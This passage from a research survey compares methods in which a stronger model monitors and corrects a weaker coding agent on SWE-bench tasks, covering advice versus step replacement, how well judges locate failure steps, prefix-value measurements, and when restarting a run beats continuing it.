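The main experiment used a weaker worker, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and kept GPT-5.2 as the monitor. Each method ran in two harnesses. In mini-swe-agent, the worker does everything by running shell commands, while Moatless gives it 11 tools for searching, reading, editing and testing. Token counts include both the worker and the monitor.

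| Method | mini-swe-agent: resolve rate | Tokens per task | Moatless: resolve rate | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | 17.0% | 1.42M | 24.0% | 0.32M |
| Advice every 3 steps | 33.3% | 2.38M | 33.0% | 0.48M |
| Advice every 5 steps | 34.0% | 1.75M | 30.7% | 0.39M |
| Advice every 7 steps | 26.3% | 1.33M | 31.0% | 0.42M |
| Rules with stock messages | 24.0% | 1.37M | 25.7% | 0.46M |
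| LivePlan | 26.7% | 1.47M | 35.3% | 0.51M |
| Cadence | 42.3% | 1.03M | 39.7% | 0.48M |

Cadence solved 76 more tasks than the unaided worker in mini-swe-agent and 47 more in Moatless. Its lead over every other method was unlikely to be due to chance, except for its 13-task lead over LivePlan in Moatless. Supervision reduced total token use in mini-swe-agent, where the unaided worker had used a great many tokens, but increased it by half in Moatless.

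Whether rules or fixed intervals were better for triggering advice also depended on the harness. LivePlan beat advice every five steps in Moatless, as it did in the tests of Liu and colleagues, but did worse than it in mini-swe-agent. Wang and colleagues suggest that a program can easily tell the phase of a run from the name of a structured tool, but not from a free-form shell command. Neither kind of trigger is better in general, so a developer would need to compare them in the harness they plan to use.

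### Replacement contributes more than the schedule

Wang and colleagues removed parts of Cadence one at a time in mini-swe-agent to find out which one produced the gain. These trials and the main experiment together give resolve rates for all four combinations of schedule and intervention.

| | Inspection every 5 steps | Adaptive interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 34.0% | 35.0% |
| Advice or replacement | 42.0% | 42.3% |

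Letting the monitor replace a step adds seven or eight points on either schedule, while the adaptive interval adds at most one. When both kinds of intervention are available, the adaptive interval mainly saves work, reducing inspections from 8.0 to 5.9 per task and total tokens from 1.20 million to 1.03 million. Inspecting every three steps with both interventions reached 45.7%, higher than Cadence, but the difference may be due to chance and that schedule needed 12.5 inspections per task.

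Wang and colleagues defend the adaptive interval by comparing it with a fixed one. A monitor that looked every seven steps made 5.1 inspections per task, nearly as few as Cadence, but the worker solved only 33.3% of the tasks. This supports their view that the timing of inspections matters when their number is limited. However, the advantage depends on the settings. Cadence reached 36.0% with a starting interval of 7, 34.0% with a growth of 6 steps, and 37.0% and 41.0% with two other settings. The published default did best of the five settings they tried, but all five ran on the same 300 tasks, so its lead may be partly luck.

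Replacement probably helps because the worker doesn't have to take extra steps to undo a bad edit. Wang and colleagues tested making every intervention a replacement, even where the monitor had found nothing seriously wrong. The resolve rate was 38.0%, compared with 35.0% when every intervention was advice. The advice-only runs also used 12% more tokens.

Two reviewers then read all 246 solved runs from both harnesses. They judged that 112 of them would probably have failed without an intervention, and the unaided worker had failed 90 of those tasks. Replacement was decisive in 88 of the 112 runs and advice in 24. In one task, the worker had to make Django, a framework for building websites, clear a record's identifying key when it deletes the record. The worker put the repair in the standard deletion path, but the affected records take a faster one. The monitor blocked the submission and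 named the fast path, and the worker corrected its repair. In the shop example, the same check could stop a worker from submitting a change to how the invoice prints the total instead of how pricing.py calculates it.

Of the 112 runs, 31 did not need such insight. In these, the worker had planned a valid change but failed to carry it out, for example because an edit command silently did nothing. All but two of these failures occurred in mini-swe-agent, so a better editing tool might have prevented many of them without a second model.

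A monitor can replace only the steps it inspects, so one approach is to make it small enough to inspect every step. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters to do this. During training, a larger model judged each action after seeing what followed, and the small models learned to make the same judgement without seeing it. The monitor, HiSentinel, allows an action, rejects it with advice or pauses the run to ask a person. It improved task completion by up to 14% on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and by up to 10% on 100 tasks that lacked important details. With so few tasks, these results are only early evidence that small monitors can work.

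### Stronger workers gain less

Cadence helped stronger workers much less than weaker ones. In mini-swe-agent, with GPT-5.2 as the monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 17.0% to 42.3% (25.3 points), Qwen3-Coder-480B from 37.7% to 52.7% (15.0 points) and GPT-5-mini from 48.3% to 53.0% (4.7 points). Wang and colleagues attribute part of this decline in gains to short runs, since GPT-5-mini finished in about 27 steps and the monitor checked it only 3.2 times on average. LivePlan also helped its strongest worker least.

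The monitor's own ability could also limit how much a worker improves. The two stronger workers started almost 11 points apart, but both ended near 53% with GPT-5.2 as the monitor, possibly because GPT-5.2 could not solve many more of these tasks itself. The choice of monitor does affect the result. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the worker, the resolve rate reached 42.3% with GPT-5.2 as the monitor, 37.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 33.3% with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

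GPT-5-mini solved at least as many tasks with a simpler monitor as with Cadence. The earlier trial of fixed intervals used the same worker, monitor, harness and tasks as Cadence's. With advice every three steps, GPT-5-mini solved 37 of the 155 tasks it had failed before and at least 128 of the 145 it had solved, for a total of at least 165, compared with 159 with Cadence. Total use was about 0.58 million tokens per task with the simpler monitor and 0.46 million with Cadence, so the adaptive design saved tokens with this worker but did not help it solve more tasks.

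### Would the monitor do better alone?

None of the Cadence experiments tested GPT-5.2 working alone. The published results therefore show that a weak worker improves when a stronger model supervises it, but not that supervision is the best use of the stronger model. GPT-5.2 is probably a better worker than any of the three models it supervised. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) lists scores of 70.8% for GPT-5.2 and 62.4% for GPT-5 mini, each working alone in mini-swe-agent. A later model, GPT-5.4, solved 56.0% of SWE-bench Lite alone in the same harness, according to *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026). That is higher than any supervised pair scored in the Cadence experiments, but it doesn't show how GPT-5.2 would have scored alone.

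*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) includes such a run for another system, in which a worker learns when to consult a stronger model. On SWE-bench Verified, the worker alone solved 18.0% of the tasks for $11.48, the stronger model alone 62.0% for $45.90, and the pair 48.0% for $22.09. SWE-bench (2025), the project behind the benchmark, also found that when two models shared a run without one supervising the other, and one was clearly stronger, the score and the cost both fell between those of the two models alone. A supervised pair may therefore be a compromise between the two models rather than an improvement on the stronger one. Testing this would require comparisons at equal budgets.

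The efficiency claims for Cadence have a related weakness. Wang and colleagues measure efficiency as solved tasks per million tokens, counting worker and monitor tokens equally. But when GPT-5.2 monitors GPT-5 mini, each input token costs seven times as much for the monitor as for the worker, because OpenAI charges $1.75 per million input tokens for GPT-5.2 and $0.25 for GPT-5 mini. With GPT-5 mini as the worker, Cadence raised total token use by 31%, from 0.35 million to 0.46 million per task. If half of the extra tokens were monitor input and the rest were worker input, the bill would more than double.

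Wang and colleagues argue that any solutions leaked into the training data affect all the monitors equally, because they use the same models. A leak could still inflate Cadence's gain over the unaided worker, which has no access to anything GPT-5.2 may have memorized.

### Why corrections fail

In all of these systems, some workers did not follow good advice. Nanda and colleagues read a sample of sessions in which the worker had not recovered. The worker ignored the advice in 37% of them and ended the task too early in 22%. Another 19% failed because of faults in the editor or tools, which need a remedy other than advice. Difficult conflicts between code versions accounted for 11%, and in the remaining 11% the worker misjudged its own state.

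Outright refusal was rare with Cadence. Wang and colleagues sorted 284 failed runs by main cause and blamed the worker only if the monitor's advice had been correct and timely.

| Main cause of failure | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Worker carried out good advice only in part | 39.4% |
| Monitor misdiagnosed the problem | 26.8% |
| Monitor found the cause but gave faulty or vague advice | 22.9% |
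| Run ended before the first inspection | 8.1% |
| Worker ignored good advice | 2.8% |

Cadence's results may differ from Wink's because Cadence can replace a step, whereas Wink can only advise. The samples also differ, since Wink's contains faults that persisted and Cadence's contains tasks that failed. The early endings occurred only in Moatless, where a worker can make several tool calls in one step and finish before step 5. Counting tool calls as well as steps would let the monitor check earlier.

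Advice that the worker only partly followed also explains nearly all of the tasks that LivePlan lost. Liu and colleagues describe one run on a task that the same worker had solved alone. The advising model correctly named all five parts of the repair at step 14. The worker made some of the changes, later decided one was wrong, reversed it at step 56 and submitted an incomplete repair. Liu and colleagues propose training workers on runs that contain advice and rewarding them for carrying it out.

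A harness can also check whether the worker has followed the advice. Wang and colleagues suggest a checklist that blocks submission until the worker has dealt with every fault the monitor raised. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a milder system, which compares the worker's tool calls with the corrections it expects and sends a reminder if any are still missing shortly before submission. The system stops intervening once the worker has made all the corrections.

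Such a check could help with the 39.4% of Cadence's failures in which the worker did not finish carrying out good advice. But in almost half of the failures, the monitor had misdiagnosed the problem or given poor advice. In those cases, a strict checklist would force the worker to complete the wrong repair.

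## Can a monitor tell where a run has gone wrong?

Cadence's monitor misdiagnosed the problem in about a quarter of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. Other researchers have tested diagnosis on its own by giving a model, called a judge, the record of a finished run and asking it to name the step where the run went wrong. A judge should have an easier job than a monitor because it can read the whole run, but it seldom names the right step.

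### Judges and the first mistake

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) was an early test, using failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents answer a question together. It defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Three experts spent 84 hours looking for these errors in the logs, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their judgements. The best automatic method named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the exact step in only 14.2%.

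Newer judges also struggle with long runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed runs in which the root cause came a median of 48 steps before the end. The best existing method tested found the exact step in 13.2% of the runs, and the paper's own method found it in 24.1%. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests six judges on a benchmark called Traverse, where people had marked the first mistake in each failed run. On 306 failed SWE-bench runs, the judges' accuracy in finding that mistake ranged from 7.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 26.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges were often close, however. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the marked mistake in 48.7% of the runs.

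Failures are much easier to locate in short runs. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, asked GPT-5 to find the first failure from which an agent did not recover. It found the exact step in 80.2% of cloud-service runs, which had a median length of 3 steps, but in only 29.9% of online-retail runs, with a median of 36. Their system then derived rules that a correct run should obey, such as that a number the agent reports must match the tool's output, and gave GPT-5, the judge, a list of every violation. This raised accuracy on the retail runs to 42.7% and the average cost per run from $0.05 to $0.18. A real violation can still mislead the judge. In one run, an agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF, but the system identified the failure as a content filter blocking the agent much later, at step 51.

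### False alarms on successful runs

A monitor also has to recognise when nothing is wrong. Rahman and colleagues mixed the 306 failed SWE-bench runs with 294 correct ones. GPT-5.5 flagged 82.0% of the failed runs but, judging by its published scores, also flagged about 55% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17% of the correct runs but missed two thirds of the failures.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is far easier than locating it. They rely on the F1 score, which combines the share of failures a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. GPT-5.5 had the best score on these runs, 69.9%. But just over half of the runs had failed, so a judge that flagged every run without reading it would score 67.5%. The result is therefore weak evidence that these judges can detect failure on coding tasks.

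Training a monitor to find mistakes may help. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on runs with each step labelled correct or incorrect, and report that it locates mistakes better than the large judges. When Scout chose the best of several finished attempts, success on Terminal-Bench rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. On SWE-bench Verified it rose from 75.6% to 78.0%, but Gemini 3.0 Flash, without such training, reached 77.4% in the same role, a difference of three tasks in 500.

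Fixed rules raise false alarms too. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a rule that requires tool calls in a set order. The rule caught all 50 faults in which an agent used the wrong tool and raised no false alarms on clean test runs. But it also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that passed their final check, so a developer who tested it only on the clean runs would have overestimated it.

### From mistakes to lost chances

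Even a correct label may not be enough to decide whether a monitor should act. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents still solved the task 72% of the time after a first mistake, usually because a failing test exposed it. The researchers treat this figure as provisional. They also found no single turning point in about 43% of all failed runs.

Rerunning the agent with a step changed can show whether that step mattered. *DoVer* (2025) describes a system that changes a suspect message or plan and checks whether the new run does better. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements leads to success. But agents behave partly at random, so a rerun can succeed by luck even if the original step was harmless. ReplayRCA therefore also reruns the original action for comparison, according to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*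 (2026).

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, rerun the worker from many points in the same failed run. They estimate the prefix value, which is the probability that the worker succeeds if it continues from a given step with the budget it has left:

V(hₜ) = Pr(success | hₜ, with B − t steps left)

Here hₜ is the task and everything the worker has done and seen up to step *t*, and *B* is the number of steps allowed. The drop at a step is the value before it minus the value after it:

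Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

Suppose that no monitor intervenes in the shop example and the run fails after the fourth edit at step 16. An invented curve might look like this:

| After step | 0 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 0% |

The decisive step is the one with the largest drop in the chance of success. Here it is step 6, when the worker settles on invoice.py. That choice causes the test failure that first appears after the edit at step 7. The chance of success doesn't change at step 7, because the worker was already likely to make that edit. The drops add up to 60 points, which was the worker's chance of success at the start.

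The curve describes only one worker. If this worker blamed invoice.py in nearly every attempt, its chances of success would be low from the start and would hardly fall at step 6. So a step can be a mistake even if the value stays flat.

### How to measure a prefix value

Shen and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B, a model anyone can download, eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the mini-swe-agent harness with a limit of 100 steps. For each failed run they examined, they started a clean copy of the project, repeated the recorded commands up to a chosen step and compared each result with the record. They discarded about a quarter of these runs because a result differed. In the rest, the worker continued from the chosen step with its old history, its remaining steps and a new random seed. They estimated the prefix value as the share of these continuations that passed the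 benchmark's tests.

The researchers first estimate the worker's chance of success by running eight continuations from every fifth step, or every tenth after step 50. Where two neighbouring estimates differ by at least 25 percentage points, they test the steps in between, then run up to 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop. They also look for the point of no return, after which they can be confident that the worker's chance of success stays below 15%. Each curve took an average of 331 continuations, so the method suits research but needs far too much computation for a live monitor.

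Most tasks could not provide a useful curve, because the worker solved 77 of them in all eight attempts and 28 in none. A failed run is most informative if the worker sometimes solves the same task, so Shen and colleagues kept only the 21 tasks it had solved two to six times. The study's 47 failed runs came from these tasks.

### What the judges named

Four OpenAI models judged the 47 failed runs and 10 successful ones, using the prompt from Traverse.

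| Judge | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs judged free of mistakes | Named steps with no measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8 of 10 | 1 of 47 | 30 of 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 of 10 | 1 of 47 | 30 of 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 10 | 11 of 47 | 21 of 36 |
| o3 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 47 | 26 of 34 |

GPT-5.5 and o3 gave the same answer for only 21 of the 57 runs, including those where both found no mistake. The two GPT-6 judges agreed on 52, but they are closely related models, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

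Only 7 of the 188 answers on failed runs identified the decisive step. This figure probably understates the judges' accuracy, because the decisive step is itself uncertain. When Shen and colleagues simulated repeats of their own measurement, they got the same step only 28% of the time. A better test is to compare the worker's chance of success when it continues from just before and just after the step a judge named. The chance did not fall for 107 of the 162 steps named (66%), and it fell by 20 points or more for only 9. Most of the estimates use 16 continuations on each side of the step, so they could miss a small drop, but it is clear that the judges rarely found a large one.

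A person with a software-engineering background and Claude Opus 5.5 had the same difficulty when each carefully read and labelled 40 of the runs. The person flagged one of the 10 successful runs and Claude flagged none. But when steps from their labels were tested, the value did not fall at 5 of the person's 10 or at 9 of Claude's 12. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that avoiding false alarms is a separate skill from finding the step where the value falls.

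The results were similar with a weaker worker, Qwen3.5-9B. Both GPT-6 judges flagged all 10 of its successful runs, and only 14 of 240 answers on its failed runs named the decisive step. At 63% of the steps that the judges named, the value did not fall.

Both workers came from the same model family and used the same harness, and the main one ran with reasoning mode off. A worker that reasons at length might write down a wrong idea earlier, where a judge could find it. The labels were also assigned in hindsight. A live monitor can read less of the run, but it often has a different task, such as checking whether the next edit makes sense.

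### Causes, symptoms and gradual losses

The judges often named the step where a wrong idea became visible. In one run, the worker had to fix the spacing of plots in Matplotlib, a charting library. It succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from the end of step 5. At step 6, it searched for a different part of the code because it thought the fault must be there. It succeeded in none of the 32 continuations after that step. The search was harmless, but the worker had committed to the wrong explanation. Three judges named step 17, where the worker first stated that explanation in full. The fourth, o3, named step 49, where a test passed.

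In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came at or before the worker's first edit. Only 6% of decisive steps were edits, compared with 31% of the steps the judges named. A monitor that waits for a suspicious edit will therefore often intervene after the decisive step.

Many runs went wrong gradually. Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if a single drop in the chance of success accounts for at least half of the total loss, and an erosion otherwise. They counted 17 cliffs and 30 erosions. In one erosion, the worker wrongly suspected a function in SymPy, a mathematics library, and its chance of success fell over more than twenty steps. A judge that must name a single step has no good answer for such a run. A monitor also has more time to react to an erosion. The point of no return came a median of 13 steps after the largest drop in erosions, compared with 2 steps in cliffs.

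### Restarting at the measured point

Shen and colleagues then calculated how much restarting would help. They defined the restart point as the first step at which a fresh attempt, limited to the remaining steps, is at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. Without restarts, a random run on the affected tasks had a 44% chance of success. Restarting failed runs at the restart point raised the chance to 57%, while restarting where a judge identified a mistake lowered it to between 36% and 41%.

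False alarms explain most of this difference for the GPT-6 judges. Restarting at GPT-6.1 Sol's label would rescue 32% of failed runs, slightly more than the 29% at the measured point. But the same judge also flagged 8 of the 10 successful runs, and restarting those risks losing a success. GPT-5.5 and o3 raised fewer false alarms, but their labels came after about 40 steps on average, which left too little time for a fresh attempt. Shen and colleagues had no curves for successful runs, so they assumed that the measured policy would never restart one, an assumption that would need to be tested for a live monitor.

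The 57% is also too optimistic because in 13 of the 30 runs with a restart point, that point was step 0, before the worker had done anything. Restarting there is just another first attempt, and no monitor could know at that stage that the run would fail. The published figures for each run imply that these 13 restarts account for about two fifths of the 13-point gain.

An online check supports the rest. Shen and colleagues made eight real restarts for each of the 30 runs, and 39% succeeded. The predicted rate was 45%, and the estimated rate for continuing was 26%. In the 13 runs with a restart point at step 0, restarting did no better than continuing (26% against 27%). In the other 17, restarts succeeded 49% of the time, against 25% for continuing. Some of that gap may be because the researchers chose points where the estimated value happened to be low, but it is large enough to suggest that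 a well-timed restart helps.

The gain was smaller when Qwen3.5-9B was the worker, at 5 points, and restarting at the points the judges labeled again lowered success. Qwen3.5-9B ran out of steps in 58% of continuations, which failed one of the study's checks, so its restart results are less reliable than its label results.

### How a monitor can help without finding the decisive step

A monitor can give useful advice without knowing where the error began, if it has a better idea than the worker's. In the shop run, advice at step 16 to look for the code that computes the total would help even if the monitor did not know that the trouble began at step 6. The prefix value measures what the worker would achieve alone, so a run past its point of no return may still be recoverable with advice, if enough steps remain and the worker can undo its edits.

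Some of the results from live supervision fit this explanation. PAUSE's plan improved the resolve rate even though the worker received it at the first source-code edit. If that worker behaved like the one that Shen and colleagues measured, the largest loss had usually happened by that point. Cadence's monitor rescued the Django repair very late in the run, by blocking its submission. Curves for the same worker with and without a monitor would test the explanation directly, but Shen and colleagues measured only unaided workers.

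The accuracy a monitor needs depends on what it does next. A worker can ignore mistaken advice, though the periodic adviser that Liu and colleagues tested misled a worker that had already found the bug. A cold restart discards everything, so the monitor must be right that the run is failing, but it doesn't need to know why. It may be able to predict failure from a partial record. A rollback depends most on identifying the exact step. On the invented curve, returning the shop run to the end of step 6 would restore a 20% chance of success, while returning it to the end of step 5 would restore 60%.

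## When is it better to restart a run than to continue it?

A cold restart gives up whatever chance the current run still has, so it makes sense only if a fresh run is more likely to succeed with the budget that remains. The prefix value V(hₜ) measures the current run's chance. If F(b) is the probability that a fresh run solves the task within *b* steps, and the whole budget is *B* steps, the rule is to restart after step *t* when

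F(B − t) > V(hₜ)

On the invented curve for the shop run, the worker's chance of success falls to 20% at step 6, when it settles on invoice.py. Suppose the budget is 40 steps and a fresh run solves the task within 34 steps 55% of the time. Restarting after step 6 would then raise the chance of success by 35 percentage points. By step 30 the current run would be hopeless, but a fresh run would have only ten steps to find and repair the bug, so it might be better to stop and save the tokens.

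Reading the current run gives a monitor some evidence about V. It gives little about F, because F depends on how often this worker solves this task from the beginning, and one troubled run doesn't show much about that. Shen and colleagues found points where a restart helped, but only by rerunning the worker hundreds of times.

### Why restarts help some programs

The theory of restarts is older than language models and concerns randomised programs whose answers are always right but whose running times vary widely. Suppose a program finishes within 10 steps half the time and otherwise gets stuck for good. One run of 30 steps succeeds 50% of the time, while at least one of three 10-step runs succeeds 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time. But if every run needs 11 steps, a program that restarts after 10 never finishes. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, prove more generally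 that for any cutoff shorter than the budget, there is a pattern of running times for which never restarting is better.

If developers know how the running times vary, they can calculate the best cutoff. In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman devised a schedule for programs whose running times are unknown. The lengths of successive runs, in some chosen unit, are

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

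After every two runs of one length, the schedule makes a run twice as long. It spends about as much time on short runs as on long ones, so no wrong guess about the right length wastes much of the total. If the best fixed cutoff needs an average time of *T*, the schedule needs at most a constant times *T* log *T*. According to the research blog Graduate Descent, this constant can make the schedule slower in practice than a program that never restarts.

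Coding agents do not fit this theory well. A worker often stops with a wrong answer, and nobody may notice. A worker also cannot solve some tasks, however often it tries. Finally, the guarantee is about the average time until success, but a coding agent usually has a fixed budget and gets no credit for a run that would have succeeded after the budget ran out.

Jain and Vedam had GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash make five attempts at each of seven SymPy tasks, with up to 30 model calls per attempt. They then used the records to calculate what would have happened if the harness had split the 30 calls into shorter runs. Luna usually succeeded early, and restarting it after 16 calls would have raised its success rate from 82.9% to 85.1%. The same cutoff would have lowered DeepSeek's rate from 68.6% to 26.3%, because many of its solutions came after call 16. Luby's schedule would have lowered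 both models' rates, to between 45.7% and 67.4% for Luna, depending on the settings, and to zero for DeepSeek, because none of its runs would have been long enough to finish.

Even Luna's small gain came from a single failed run on one task. On 12 further tasks, the 16-call cutoff gained nothing. Luna solved seven of them before the cutoff in every attempt, and its only success on the other five came at call 23. These calculations also count a run as finished as soon as its code passes the hidden tests, but a real harness could not detect that moment.

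### What a false alarm costs

A monitor can replace the fixed cutoff by flagging only the runs that seem likely to fail. Suppose 60 of 100 runs would succeed if left alone, and the monitor flags half of the runs that would fail and a fifth of those that would succeed.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail | 20 | 20 |
| Would succeed | 12 | 48 |

If left alone, 12 of the 32 flagged runs (37.5%) would succeed. Restarting all 32 therefore increases the number of successes only if fresh attempts at the same tasks succeed more than 37.5% of the time. If 60% of fresh attempts succeed, about 19 of the 32 tasks will be completed and total successes will rise from 60 to 67. At a 25% success rate, only 8 will be completed and the total will fall to 56.

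Jain and Vedam give the general formula. Let *q* be the share of runs that would succeed, τ the share of failing runs that the monitor flags, and φ the share of succeeding runs that it flags. A restart pays if the success rate *p* of fresh attempts, within the remaining budget, satisfies

p > qφ / ((1 − q)τ + qφ)

With the numbers above, this is 0.12 / (0.20 + 0.12) = 0.375. The formula shows why a monitor's accuracy alone cannot justify a restart. In one of the paper's examples, half of the runs would succeed if left alone, and the monitor classifies 90% of all runs correctly. Restarting every run it flags lowers the success rate by five percentage points if fresh attempts always fail, and raises it by 35 points if they succeed 80% of the time.

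The average success rate of 60% is probably too high an estimate for the flagged runs, because many of them are attempts at hard tasks. In the extreme case, the outcome depends only on the task, and the worker always solves 60 of the tasks and never solves the other 40. The 32 fresh attempts would then repeat the old results, with 12 successes and 20 failures, for the same success rate of 37.5%. Restarting would add expense without producing more successes, and it would produce fewer if the smaller remaining budget cut off some of the 12.

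### Telling a bad attempt from a hard task

In real coding runs, attempts at the same task come fairly close to always ending the same way. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 147,002 recorded runs from two public collections. The workers were Qwen3-Coder, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 in the OpenHands harness, and Qwen3.5 in SWE-agent. Each of these four settings scored at least 0.71 on a scale where 1 means that all attempts at a task end the same way.

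To test whether a monitor can recognise a bad attempt, the researchers gave several predictors the first part of each run. They then paired successful runs with failed ones and counted how often each predictor gave the successful run the higher score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. After 20,000 tokens, a predictor that counted the worker's actions ranked 61% of pairs correctly in the largest setting when the two runs could come from different tasks. When both runs were attempts at the same task, it ranked about half of them correctly, so it had apparently learned to recognise hard tasks rather than bad attempts.

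To try to remove this confusion, the researchers trained a predictor only on tasks with both successes and failures, but it also scored 50% on attempts at the same task. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters also scored 50% on such attempts, in a test on 32,406 runs. The workers were already active, since 87.5% of the runs in the largest setting had included a test command and about a third had included an edit.

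Another predictor shows that a good overall score can be misleading. It was given only the success rate of other attempts at the same task. It ranked 97% of pairs of runs correctly when the two runs could come from different tasks, but it had no way to distinguish two attempts at the same task.

Better signals came too late to be of much use. In the largest setting, accuracy on attempts at the same task rose to 54% after 40,000 tokens and 56% after 60,000, but by then only 23% of the runs were still going.

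### How restarts compared with continuing

Srinivasan and colleagues next calculated what would happen if a harness acted on these predictions. Their replay stops a run after 20,000 tokens if its score is below a threshold and draws a replacement at random from the other recorded attempts at that task. The stopped run and its replacement share one token limit. With a limit of 75,000, a replacement counts as a success only if it succeeded within the remaining 55,000 tokens. For comparison, a second policy stops the same share of runs at random.

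The results below use the 75,000-token limit and a threshold that flags half of the runs still going. The figures for random restarts were calculated from the published differences.

| Worker and harness | Continue | Restart low-scoring runs | Restart random runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, OpenHands | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5, OpenHands | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
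| Qwen3.5, SWE-agent | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |

Continuing solved the most tasks in every setting. It also used fewer tokens on average, because each replacement had to explore the code again. Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven thresholds and four token limits, which made 224 combinations of setting, limit, threshold and restart policy. In 216 of them, continuing matched or beat restarting on both success rate and token use, and beat it on at least one. Seven were exact ties. In the remaining one, restarting raised the success rate by 0.003 points and used 376 more tokens per run.

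With Qwen3.5, restarting low-scoring runs beat random restarts by up to two points. This can happen even if the scores can't distinguish better from worse attempts at the same task, as long as they tend to be lower on hard tasks. In an invented example, continuing a run succeeds 90% of the time on an easy task and 10% on a hard one, while restarting succeeds 70% and 5% of the time. Restarting a random half of the runs on each task gives an average success rate of 43.75%. Restarting every run on the hard task and none on the easy one gives 47.5%, because a restart lowers the success rate by 5 points on the hard task and 20 on the easy one. Continuing every run would still be best, at 50%.

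Srinivasan and colleagues separate this effect from real detection of bad attempts. For each run *i*, let Dᵢ be the scoring policy's probability of stopping it minus the random policy's, and let vᵢ be the expected gain from restarting it. With *N* runs in total, of which nₜ are still going on task *t*, the difference between the policies is the sum of two parts:

between tasks: (1/N) Σₜ nₜ D̄ₜ v̄ₜ

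within tasks: (1/N) Σₜ Σᵢ (Dᵢ − D̄ₜ)(vᵢ − v̄ₜ)

A bar marks the average over the runs on one task. In the invented example, choosing between tasks contributes 3.75 points and choosing between attempts contributes zero. In the real data for Qwen3.5 in SWE-agent, choosing between tasks contributed 1.75 of the 1.98 points and choosing between attempts only 0.24 (the two don't add up exactly because of rounding). Across the four settings, the contribution from choosing between attempts ranged from −0.11 to 0.24 points.

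The count of 216 out of 224 makes the evidence look broader than it is. Two of the four limits, 30,000 and 50,000 tokens, left a replacement with only 10,000 or 30,000 tokens, and at least 91% of runs need more than that. A restart therefore had little chance of winning in half of the combinations. The two larger limits are a fairer test, and continuing won in 111 of those 112 combinations. With no limit, a replacement is about as likely to succeed as any other attempt at the task, so a restart mainly adds the tokens used by the abandoned run to the total.

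The study's only language-model monitor was tiny, read at most 4,096 tokens and gave one verdict at a fixed point. A large model that read the whole record or ran its own tests might do better, although the large judges that Shen and colleagues tested were also poor at telling good runs from bad ones. The study replayed recorded attempts instead of restarting runs live, and every simulated restart was cold.

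### Offering the old edits to the new run

The same kind of small monitor produced a clear gain when the new worker could reuse the old code. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained to predict failure from the bug report and the worker's last eight steps. During training, the model also learned to estimate how many of the tests the repair must fix would already pass with the current code. It raises no alarm in the first 20 steps.

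After an alarm, the harness lets the worker finish its current edit, then ends the run once five steps have passed without another edit. A new session starts with an empty conversation and the original code. The new worker has a tool to view, apply or remove the old edits, and its prompt describes them as an unverified lead. The researchers decided against a written summary because summaries led the new worker to follow the old worker's mistaken reasoning.

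They tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, five times each, with Qwen3.6-27B as the worker. It resolved 66.6% alone, 66.8% with cold restarts and 71.8% when it could reuse the edits. The monitor's threshold allowed it to flag up to a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. The published percentages imply these counts for the 500 runs:

| | Cold restart | Restart with old edits |
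|---|---|---|
| Failures rescued, of 114 flagged | 23 | 33 |
| Successes lost, of 80 flagged | 22 | 7 |
| Net gain in solved runs | 1 | 26 |
| Extra tokens compared with no monitor | 18.2% | 43.8% |

Cold restarts performed much as the false-alarm calculation predicts. Of the 194 flagged runs, 41.2% would have succeeded without a restart, and 41.8% succeeded after a cold restart. Cold restarts succeeded in 72.5% of the cases where the original run would have succeeded, but in only 20.2% of the cases where it would have failed. Task difficulty probably explains much of that gap.

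Keeping the old edits helped mainly by limiting the damage from false alarms. The edit-preserving restart solved 25 more runs than the cold restart. Of these, 15 were successes that a cold restart would have lost and 10 were extra rescues. Letting the worker finish its edit also mattered. When the harness cut the run off at the alarm, the share of flagged successes that it lost rose from 8.8% to 18.8%.

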